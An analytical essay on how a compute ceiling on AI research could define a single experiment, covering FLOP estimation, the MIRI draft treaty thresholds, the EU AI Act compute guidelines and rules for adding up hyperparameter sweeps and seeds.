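# What counts as one experiment under a compute ceiling on AI research

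## What a compute ceiling on experiments limits

A compute ceiling on AI experiments forbids any experiment that uses more than a set number of computing operations, or allows it only under supervision. The idea comes from proposals to slow or halt the development of more capable AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and meter far more easily than they can police ideas. Several proposals therefore set a numerical limit on the size of training runs. A ceiling on experiments would apply the same method to research.

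A rule that sets a compute ceiling on experiments has to define what counts as one experiment. Suppose the rule requires approval for any experiment above 10^22 operations, and a laboratory trains a hundred small models at 1.2 × 10^20 operations each. Each model uses a little over 1 percent of the ceiling, but together they use 1.2 × 10^22 operations and exceed it. Whether the laboratory needs approval depends on whether it ran one experiment or a hundred.

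### Operations, and how to estimate them

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI chips use. FLOP measures the amount of work, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip in this field, is rated at 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

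A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it reads text in fragments called tokens. To process one token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, use that figure to cost a set of experiments that only run finished models. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

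training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. This would take a single H100 about 34 hours at its full rated speed, which real training never reaches. Training the laboratory's hundred models at that speed would take sixteen H100s about nine days.

Researchers still budget their work this way, with refinements. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes an automated search for new model designs. Its formula counts six operations per token for each weight in the model's main matrices, plus three times the forward-pass operations of other substantial computation. Every candidate design gets the same allowance, which at the small scale is about 1.56 × 10^19 FLOP, enough to train the reference design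 on 15 billion tokens. About 640 candidates at that allowance would together use 10^22 FLOP. An automated search could reach that total through small trials, without anyone deciding to start a large experiment.

### Where a hundred runs come from

A training run is one continuous process that adjusts a model's parameters from their starting values to their final ones. Researchers usually do more than one run.

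The laboratory's hundred runs might be a hyperparameter sweep, in which the team trains the same model with different learning rates, batch sizes or other settings to find out which work best. They might repeat a single configuration with a hundred different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, to show how much of a result is luck. They might produce an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose outputs the team combines. Or each run might start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, left by the previous run, which would make the hundred small runs a single long training run.

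All four cases use the same amount of compute, but the laboratory ends up with something different in each. How much that difference matters depends on the purpose of the ceiling.

### A capable model, or a new way to train one

One reason for a ceiling is to keep anyone from producing a dangerously capable model. A government with that aim would presumably rather limit capability directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, makes the case for limiting compute instead in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody can know what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late to contain it, but a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. MIRI concedes that compute is a rough proxy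 for capability, because a model with better data and algorithms can outperform one trained with more compute.

For this purpose, the ceiling should count all the computation that went into one set of parameters. The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses this unit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he asks for a hard cap on the computation "that goes into a neural network". On this view the sweep looks fairly harmless, because the laboratory keeps only the best of its hundred models, and that model took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train. The other ninety-nine helped to choose its settings but contributed nothing to its weights. In the chain of checkpoints, however, the whole 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP went into the final model's weights.

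The other reason for a ceiling is to slow the growth of knowledge about how to train models. A better training method lets everyone who learns it build a stronger model with the same compute, so a limit on model size gradually becomes less effective. For this purpose, discarded runs matter a great deal, because researchers learn from a learning rate that fails or a seed that gives a different answer. The natural total is therefore the compute used by all the runs that went into the finding.

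Barnett (2025), also at MIRI, added up compute this way in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett took 36 techniques used in two openly released families of language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found the paper that introduced each one. Where a paper gave enough detail, Barnett summed the compute of every model trained for it, including ablations, which are runs in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. By this count, the experiments for the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture underlying today's language models, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a third of the compute of one small run in the laboratory's sweep.

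Even adding up the compute for a whole paper requires deciding which work to include. Barnett leaves out failed attempts that were never published, follow-up work that tested a technique at larger scale, and the earlier research on which it built. His totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. A regulator who counted the compute behind each finding would face the same decisions, and the laboratory would have every reason to argue for including less. Some findings also take very few FLOP. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop, although its developers needed hardware with the speed of about fifty H100s to test it.

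Even careful work can also switch between units. Barnett defines a FLOP cap as a limit on what one actor may use in a period, such as 10^21 a month, but in the caption to the main chart asks how many techniques would have survived a limit on training runs. A paper whose experiments total 10^21 FLOP, with no single run above 10^20, would break a cap of 5 × 10^20 on the total but comply with the same cap on each run. Barnett finds that about half of the techniques would have fitted under a cap as low as GPT-2's training compute. Under a per-run cap, that share would, if anything, be higher.

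Someone worried about the knowledge that experiments produce still has a reason to watch single runs. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher also cites research which found that the gains from several of the most consequential innovations vary with scale. Only a large run can show whether such an idea holds up at scale, so a ceiling on single runs would block that test even if it allowed every small run. It is hard to say how much this would slow research because, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established how far frontier research depends on compute.

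### Limits on training runs: the MIRI draft

Anyone who drafts a per-experiment ceiling will be adapting a rule made for training runs. A detailed example is the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would sort training runs by size:

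| Compute of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Ban |

The ban on further training of existing models starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP. In the middle band, the developer must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the training in writing before it begins. The coalition's technical body could also authorise exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

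Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. The Strict Threshold is slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Monitored Threshold is about what sixteen H100s can do in a week, and sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, so hobbyists should not cross the threshold by accident. To reach the Strict Threshold in a single run, the same sixteen chips would need 730 days, which MIRI calls unprecedentedly long and open to detection. But in that time they could instead complete a hundred separate runs just under the Monitored Threshold, using nearly 10^24 FLOP in total, and the training rules would not require a report on any of them.

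What the ceiling limits therefore depends heavily on how a training run is defined. Scher and colleagues define it as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". The draft contains no rule on whether to add up the runs inside such a search.

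The definition can be read in two ways. The search as a whole is listed among the things that each count as a training run, so one can argue that a sweep is a single run and its operations should be added together. The laboratory's hundred models would then total 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval. But the definition uses the singular "an AI's parameters", and a sweep optimizes the parameters of a hundred AIs. On that reading, each model is a separate run of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the laboratory may proceed without telling anyone. The thresholds are meant to limit capable models, which favours the second reading. The explicit mention of searches favours the first, since the individual trials would have counted as training runs anyway. There is also no figure for "large-scale". The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same wording, so it doesn't settle the question, and MIRI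 acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities that need more work.

A separate part of the draft, Article VIII, restricts research by its subject matter, whatever the size of the experiment. It covers work that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or sharply cut the compute they need, decentralised training methods that could escape monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A new training algorithm tested with only 10^18 FLOP can therefore fall under a ban, while a run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP with familiar methods needs no permission. The draft combines the tests of size and subject matter only above the Monitored Threshold, where a run may use only techniques from an approved list.

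The draft limits models by compute and knowledge by subject matter. A per-experiment ceiling would use compute to limit knowledge. Article VIII needs a standing office to interpret which research is restricted and to keep revising the answer, whereas a numerical limit leaves less room for disputes over wording. Scher and colleagues make that argument for their training thresholds. But a limit on training runs could use the model as its natural unit, at least roughly, while research has no such unit and the drafter has to define one.

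### Proposals of 2026

No known proposal from 2026 defines restricted research by how much compute an experiment uses. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on MIRI's training thresholds and, like the MIRI proposal, restricts research by subject. In a paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher deliberately leaves open what they should cover. One mechanism in the paper would classify AI chip activity to detect forbidden experiments, but Scher warns that most realistic definitions of restricted research would not be simple to enforce this way.

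*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), by two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, comes closest to proposing a compute test. It would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. To restrict research that AI systems carry out on their own, the inspectors could pick out the jobs using the most compute and audit whether they serve capabilities research. Any objection would be based on the subject of the work rather than the amount of compute. This screen still depends on what counts as one job, because a company could move a large job down the inspectors' list by splitting it into fifty.

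Other proposals apply to the whole company. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, replied that the term was vague and proposed thresholds for the riskiest research activities, but did not specify those activities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, among other options, that companies use only models at least about nine months old for AI research. In November the AI Futures Project (2026) added a proposal to pace AI by reallocating compute. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares six pacing rules, including a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, and a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe. A regulator could apply any of these rules without deciding where one experiment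 ends.

The Workshop on Methods and Opportunities at Small Scale, an academic workshop, uses a per-run ceiling as an entry rule. Its call for papers (2026) set a soft cap of 10^20 FLOP "for any single run" in the main track and required authors to report estimated FLOP budgets for their experiments. The organisers gave no rule for adding runs together, so a hundred runs of 9 × 10^19 FLOP each would satisfy the cap, although the 1-billion-parameter example above would exceed it by a fifth.

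Bangera and Gupta, writing for this workshop, compared the cap on a single training run with the total compute of all their experiments, about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. None of that compute was training, since every experiment used finished models. This comparison did no harm because their total was hundreds of times below the cap. But for a paper with twenty training runs of 9 × 10^19 FLOP each, the same comparison would put the total at eighteen times the cap, even though each run is under it and the paper is eligible.

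## Which operations count

The compute figure for each run, and therefore the experiment's total, depends on which of the chips' operations count. A rule that counts only training, for example, would count Bangera and Gupta's whole study as using zero compute.

Besides updating parameters, a research project uses its chips to generate training data, test models, train helper models and redo calculations to save memory. Some of its runs also crash or lead nowhere. A drafter has to decide whether each of these counts.

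### The European rule

The most detailed rule in force is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines interpret the European Union's 2024 AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The only version on the Commission's download page is dated 18 July 2025.

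The Commission defines training compute in two ways, one for each of the Act's main categories. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Here training compute means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. For this higher threshold the Commission uses cumulative compute, which as a general rule takes in everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. It then makes exceptions:

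| Operations | Part of cumulative compute? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | Yes, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Not named, but the general rule covers them |
| Evaluations | No, if purely diagnostic |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No, if they helped only through lessons learnt by humans |
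| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

The compute behind merged weights also counts, while the compute that trained a teacher model for distillation does not.

The annex was written for a law about products, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. When the Commission chose its 10^23 threshold, it also dropped several small models from its reference examples because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The annex is still the best list to start from, but someone drafting a ceiling on research has to check each exclusion again.

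### Data that models write

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Developers often generate far more of it than they use. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

Including the compute used to generate samples, even discarded ones, can change the total a great deal. Suppose the model that generates the samples is the same size as the model trained on them, all samples are equally long, and training goes over each kept sample once. Training on a sample then takes three times as much compute as generating it. If generating one sample takes 2 units of compute, generating 100 samples takes 200 units and training on the 10 that are kept takes 60, so the Commission's count is 260. Counting only the kept samples would give 80, and counting training alone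 would give 60.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that the compute used to generate most synthetic data should not count, because a finished dataset can train any number of models, much like text written by people. They also worry that counting it would treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

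The Commission followed the preamble but exempted publicly accessible generated data, which developers may be unable to tell apart from other public text. The exemption is fair to a developer who collected the data from the web without knowing its origin. It makes less sense for the laboratory that generated the data, which could remove the compute from its count by publishing the dataset. A ceiling on research should count the compute an experimenter uses to generate data for an experiment, whether or not anyone publishes the data.

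The same issue matters more in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training then adjusts its parameters according to how well each attempt went. These attempts, or rollouts, can use far more compute than the updates. Erben and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

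Erben and colleagues would count rollouts of this kind, because they depend on the current state of the model and lose much of their value for training any other. The Commission's cumulative count also covers them, since they are data generated to improve the model. It is less clear whether the Commission's narrower definition does, because a rollout contributes to an update but is not itself an update. The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning and self-play among its examples of training runs, which suggests that Scher and colleagues meant to include the rollouts, but the draft does not list operations as the Commission does. A drafter should name rollouts explicitly.

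### Lessons learnt by humans

The exclusion that matters most for research covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's two examples are failed experiments in generating synthetic data and "exploratory research projects that result in more efficient training techniques".

This is sensible for a rule about models, because every model benefits from years of earlier experiments, many by other people, and nobody could say what share of that compute belongs to which model. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about what they call discarded branches, the experiments that test ideas but leave nothing in the final parameters. They think such work advances the field in general and that only the final training run should count.

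A ceiling on research exists to limit this kind of work. If the laboratory from the previous section trains its hundred models, writes up what it learned and deletes them all, it has used 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and produced only lessons learnt by humans. Under the Commission's exclusion, none of that compute would count towards any model. A research ceiling that copied the annex would therefore exempt nearly everything it was meant to limit. Barnett's method, which adds up the compute for all the models trained for a paper, is the better guide here.

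The exclusion also covers a lot of compute. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spent the rest on scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other development work. Some of that, such as private synthetic data, would still count under the European rule, but much of it looks like the exploratory work that the Commission leaves out.

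The word "humans" causes a further problem now that AI systems run experiments. In the automated search for new model designs described in the previous section, AI agents can read the results and choose the next design. Read literally, the exclusion would not apply to lessons learned only by AI agents, so the compute for 640 candidate designs could count towards a model that used the winning one. That compute would not count if a human team ran the same trials. The Commission probably didn't intend this difference, but a rule that borrows the phrase will have the same ambiguity.

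Evaluating a model already on the market does not make it more capable, and regulators want more of this testing, so the Commission leaves out purely diagnostic work. In research, however, experimenters often use tests to find out which design is better, and in a study like Bangera and Gupta's, the test is the entire experiment. One workable rule would be to count tests that researchers use to compare methods or choose between versions, and to exempt tests for dangerous behaviour.

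That distinction will be hard to enforce. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training techniques on safety grounds, since the same technique often improves capabilities too, and a laboratory could describe many comparisons as safety tests. Under the MIRI draft, officials would decide, since its technical body may authorise exceptions, including for safety evaluations.

### Crashes, helper models and repeated work

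Not all failed runs deserve the same treatment. Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, but training becomes unstable 80 percent of the way through, and the team starts again from scratch with a lower learning rate. The final model took 9 × 10^21 FLOP, but the laboratory used 1.62 × 10^22. A rule about models can ignore the abandoned attempt, but a research ceiling should count it, because the team learned from it that the higher learning rate doesn't work. If failed runs didn't count, a laboratory would also have a reason to call its runs failures.

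Repeating work after a hardware fault is different because it produces no new knowledge. When a chip breaks, the team usually goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. A drafter could exempt those steps with little downside. They also use little compute, at least in well-run training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 reduced efficiency by only about 1 percent.

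Auxiliary models help to train the main model. A reward model, for instance, scores the main model's answers, and a value function predicts how well an attempt will turn out. The Commission does not count the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues mostly agree, because nobody can say how much of a reward model's training ends up as capability in the main model. They make an exception when two models train against each other and each depends on the other's current state.

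Excluding auxiliary models from a research ceiling would leave a large gap. If a value function is as big as the main model and trains on the same tokens, leaving it out halves the compute counted for updates. And for a team that studies reward models, the auxiliary model is the subject of the experiment. It would be simpler to count any auxiliary model the team trains for the experiment and leave out those it takes ready-made.

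An amount of compute that is negligible in training a large model can also be large at research scale. Erben and colleagues calculated the compute used in one stage of training Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In this stage the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, while a frozen copy of it serves as a reference. Training took 6 operations per parameter per token and the frozen copy took 2, which comes to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP over 150 million tokens. This is negligible next to the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP behind the whole model, and Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. But it is five times the small-scale workshop's cap of 10^20 FLOP.

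The last item on the list is recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, known as activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when needed. If a developer recomputes everything, each token needs a second forward pass, and the total rises from 6 operations per parameter to 8. The Commission excludes the extra work. A research ceiling can do the same, because recomputation makes up for a shortage of memory without adding capability or knowledge.

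### Number formats

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different widths. Developers commonly train in 16-bit formats such as FP16, and increasingly in 8-bit formats (FP8). Numbers in 32-bit format (FP32) are more precise but slower to process. Halving the width typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second.

The Commission counts every operation as one, whatever its width. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their equivalent in FP16, whichever is higher. They give no conversion rate for this, but their formula for chip capacity multiplies speed by bit length, which would make one 32-bit operation worth two 16-bit ones. On that reading, a run of 6 × 10^21 operations would count as follows:

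| Format | Commission | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 6 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| FP16 | 6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 |
| FP8 | 6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 |

The rules differ only for formats wider than 16 bits, where the MIRI draft would put this run over its Monitored Threshold of 10^22. There is little reason to count such runs double, because according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. The "whichever is higher" clause matters more for 8-bit training, since a pure FP16 equivalent would let a laboratory halve its count by switching to FP8. Counting all operations equally also prevents this, and needs no conversion.

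Neither rule deals clearly with arithmetic that is not floating-point. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with additions on one-bit weights. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such a model the usual 6 operations per parameter might fall to as little as 0.16, but they derive this from the energy each operation uses, which can fall without any reduction in the number of operations. They also recommend counting the operations the chips actually perform, which is safer. A ceiling could cover every arithmetic operation, floating-point or not.

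### One run, estimated two ways

Once the drafter has decided which operations count, someone has to work out how much compute a run uses. The Commission lets developers use any sufficiently accurate method and describes two.

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For an ordinary language model, this is the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens. The formula needs adjusting in two cases. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count. If some parameters are frozen during fine-tuning, each frozen parameter takes about 4 operations per token instead of 6. The formula also leaves out most of the operations that relate the tokens in a text to one another, which increase with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that a more detailed calculation changed the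 result by only about 6 percent.

The formula can be much less accurate for small models that read very long texts. The Commission limits it to models with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens they read at once. This condition excludes almost no models, since one with a billion parameters would fail it only on texts of about 12 billion tokens or more. Researchers often work with small models, so a research ceiling needs a stricter test.

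The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, typically 20 to 60 percent when training language models.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, keeping 64 H100s busy for five days. The architecture-based estimate is 6 × 2 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^11, or 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, just under a ceiling of 10^22 above which the laboratory needs approval. At their full rated speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s each, the H100s could have done 2.74 × 10^22 operations in that time. If the laboratory puts utilisation at 40 percent, the hardware-based estimate is 1.09 × 10^22, which is over the ceiling. At 35 percent, it is 9.6 × 10^21, the same as the architecture-based estimate.

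The source of the utilisation figure therefore matters. Developers often calculate it from the tokens processed per second and the operations the architecture requires for each token. In that case the hardware-based estimate already contains the architecture-based one, so agreement between the two proves little. If the laboratory measures every operation the chips perform, the figure will include recomputation. With full recomputation, the chips in this example would have done 1.28 × 10^22 operations at 47 percent utilisation, and the laboratory would have to subtract a quarter of them to follow the European rule.

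The Commission's own examples show how far a guess at utilisation can mislead. The annex estimates the compute of eight models but uses only one method for each. For a language model with 1 billion parameters that used 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach that total by the architecture formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest number given for any other model in the annex. Most likely, either the chips ran far below 50 percent utilisation or they spent much of their time on something other than this model's training passes.

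Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. They propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is 1.02 × 10^22 for the example run.

If they had to choose one method, they would generally prefer the hardware-based one. It is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their designs. Its weakness is that it cannot separate one kind of operation from another, so each exclusion in the rule makes it harder to use. Compute would be easier to measure under a research ceiling with few exclusions, which is another reason to drop the exclusion for lessons learnt by humans.

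### A run declared just under the ceiling

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. Developers must also document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin because developers may have to estimate compute before training is complete.

If the laboratory declares its run at 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, the true figure can be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^21 to 1.25 × 10^22. The hardware-based estimate of 1.09 × 10^22 falls within that range. The laboratory could therefore exceed the ceiling by 9 percent, declare a run below it and still meet the standard of accuracy.

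Suppose the two methods differ by the average factor of 1.4. A developer who reports the higher figure stays within the margin even if the lower one is correct, because the lower figure is only 29 percent below the higher. A developer who reports the lower figure falls outside the margin if the higher one is correct, because the higher figure is 40 percent above the lower. But the developer chooses the method, and the lower figure is the one that keeps a run under a ceiling.

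In Europe, an error of this size near the threshold does limited harm. A developer who crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Under a ceiling that bans experiments or requires approval in advance, the estimate may determine whether the work happens.

The drafter can deal with this by applying the ceiling to the top of the range. With a 30 percent margin and a ceiling of 10^22 operations, any run declared above 7.7 × 10^21 would need approval. This would catch some runs that are really below the ceiling, but a laboratory could avoid that by supplying an estimate with a smaller margin. Inspectors could also check the declared figure against chip records afterwards, although by then the researchers would have their result.

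Adding runs together does not necessarily make the total more accurate. Random errors tend to cancel out over a hundred runs, but a laboratory will usually estimate all hundred with the same formula and assumptions. If that method underestimates the compute for one run by 20 percent, it will probably underestimate the total by about 20 percent too.

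## Hyperparameter sweeps and repeated seeds

The runs in a hyperparameter sweep don't share weights, and neither do repeats of one run with new seeds. They are connected only because researchers compare their results. A ceiling on research compute therefore needs an aggregation rule, which determines when to add together the compute of several runs.

A drafter has three main options. The rule can charge the laboratory for its largest run only (to charge a run means to count its compute against the ceiling). It can charge for the whole sweep. Or it can add runs together only when they serve one question that the laboratory declared in advance. For the laboratory's hundred runs of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, the options give these totals to compare with a ceiling of 10^22:

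| Rule | 100 settings, one seed each | 100 settings, three seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Whole sweep | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| By question, if the laboratory declares one | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| By question, if it declares ten | 1.2 × 10^21 each | 3.6 × 10^21 each |

### Charging for the largest run

Under this rule the laboratory could train ten thousand models of this size without approaching the ceiling. The rule permits unlimited search at small scale and deters only large tests. It is also the easiest to apply, because an inspector can check each run separately without knowing its purpose.

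The closest published rule is in the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. It leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. In effect, only the surviving run counts. In a sweep of equal runs, the surviving run and the largest run use the same compute, but a laboratory might also train one very large model, learn from it and delete it. A research ceiling should count the compute used to train that model.

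*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that leaving out discarded branches would let developers keep substantial parts of their work away from oversight. It proposes counting all the compute a project uses on the way to its final system. This rule covers discarded branches when a project produces a system, but a sweep may produce only a chart, leaving no final system to attribute the compute to.

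When the rule counts only the largest run, a laboratory has a reason to present one long training process as a sweep of short runs, though none to disguise an actual sweep. Some training methods, described below, make this misrepresentation easy.

### Charging for the whole sweep

If every run counts, a ceiling of 10^22 allows the laboratory 83 complete runs. The rule deters wide searches and repeated runs, and it rewards anyone who finds good settings with less compute. Barnett expects researchers who are short of compute to work at smaller scales and to stop unpromising experiments sooner.

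The obvious way round the rule is to call the hundred runs two sweeps of fifty, at 6 × 10^21 FLOP each, and to start the second a month later. A definition based on dates or job names would allow this. It would be better to say that runs belong to the same sweep if the laboratory compares their results to choose a setting or support a finding. Splitting the grid then achieves nothing as long as someone reads the two halves together. (Whether two teams or companies count as one laboratory is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

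Preliminary work is harder to classify. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents propose and test changes to training recipes. The published trial counts include failed trials but leave out the compute used to prepare benchmarks, calibrate the starting point, and develop the prompts and test software. That boundary is fair for a paper about how well the search performs. But under a compute ceiling, at least the calibration runs should count, because a laboratory could do much of its searching during "calibration".

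### Charging by declared question

Here the laboratory states in advance what question it wants to answer, and the regulator adds up every run that helps answer it. The rule permits many unrelated small studies but deters a large search for a single answer. The advance declaration also prevents the laboratory from regrouping its runs after seeing the totals. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports of each activity and its purpose, which an inspector could check against the declaration.

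The problem is that the laboratory writes the question, so it can split one sweep into several questions. Suppose the hundred runs form a grid of ten learning rates and ten batch sizes (the amount of data a model processes between updates). The laboratory could declare ten questions, one about the best learning rate at each batch size. Every declaration would be true, each question would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to answer, and together the ten would cover the whole grid.

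A drafter could add that questions count as one when their answers support the same finding. But the rule would then be nearly the same as the comparison test, which counts the compute for the whole sweep. Declarations are probably more useful as evidence of which runs belong together than as the boundary of an experiment.

### The Step Law sweep

The totals can be far apart. For *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language models from scratch to learn how to predict the best learning rate and batch size from a model's size and the amount of training data. The training used nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and about 100 trillion tokens.

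For each combination of model size and data, they trained models across a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They used eighteen combinations for ordinary models and sixteen for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. They also varied the shape of the models and the mix of training data. The result, which they call the Step Law, is a pair of formulas with five fitted constants:

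learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert tokens into numbers and back, and D is the number of training tokens. To test the formulas, the team left its largest combination of N and D out of the fit and trained 120 models at that size. The formulas' settings gave a loss, or prediction error, within about 0.09 percent of the lowest that the search found.

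Each of those 120 models had 1.07 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. These were the largest runs in the study. By the usual formula, each took 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 6 percent of a 10^22 ceiling, and the 120 test runs together took 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

The study doesn't report its total FLOP, but the published configurations allow an estimate. If the grids were roughly equal in size, the average token passed through a model with about 540 million active parameters. Across 100 trillion tokens, that gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 500 times the largest run and 32 times the ceiling.

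The chip hours suggest a higher figure. A million hours at the H800's peak speed would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate implies that the chips ran at only about 9 percent of peak. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on these chips, which would put the total between 5 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure is probably closer, since Epoch AI notes that research work tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs. But if the MIRI draft added up the runs in a sweep, this uncertainty would matter a great deal, because its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is within that range.

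Counting compute separately for each research question would let the team reach almost any result it wanted. For example, it could have declared each of the 34 combinations a separate question about one kind of model. Even with 120 runs in every grid, 24 of the 34 would have stayed below 10^22.

The formulas save other people a lot of searching. For the laboratory's model, which has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens, they give a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch of about 440,000 tokens. The laboratory could skip its hundred runs if it trusted these values.

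### Searches that stop weak runs early

Sweeps don't have to train every model to the end. In successive halving, a search method, researchers train all the candidates briefly, drop the worst and give the rest more training, repeating this until one is left. An example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) starts with 81 candidates and keeps a third of them each time:

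| Round | Candidates | Length of each run, as a share of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1/81 |
| 2 | 27 | 1/27 |
| 3 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Each round uses as much compute as one full run, so the search takes the compute of five full runs instead of 81. At 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per full run, the total falls from 9.7 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the surviving runs continue from where they stopped instead of starting again, it falls to 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

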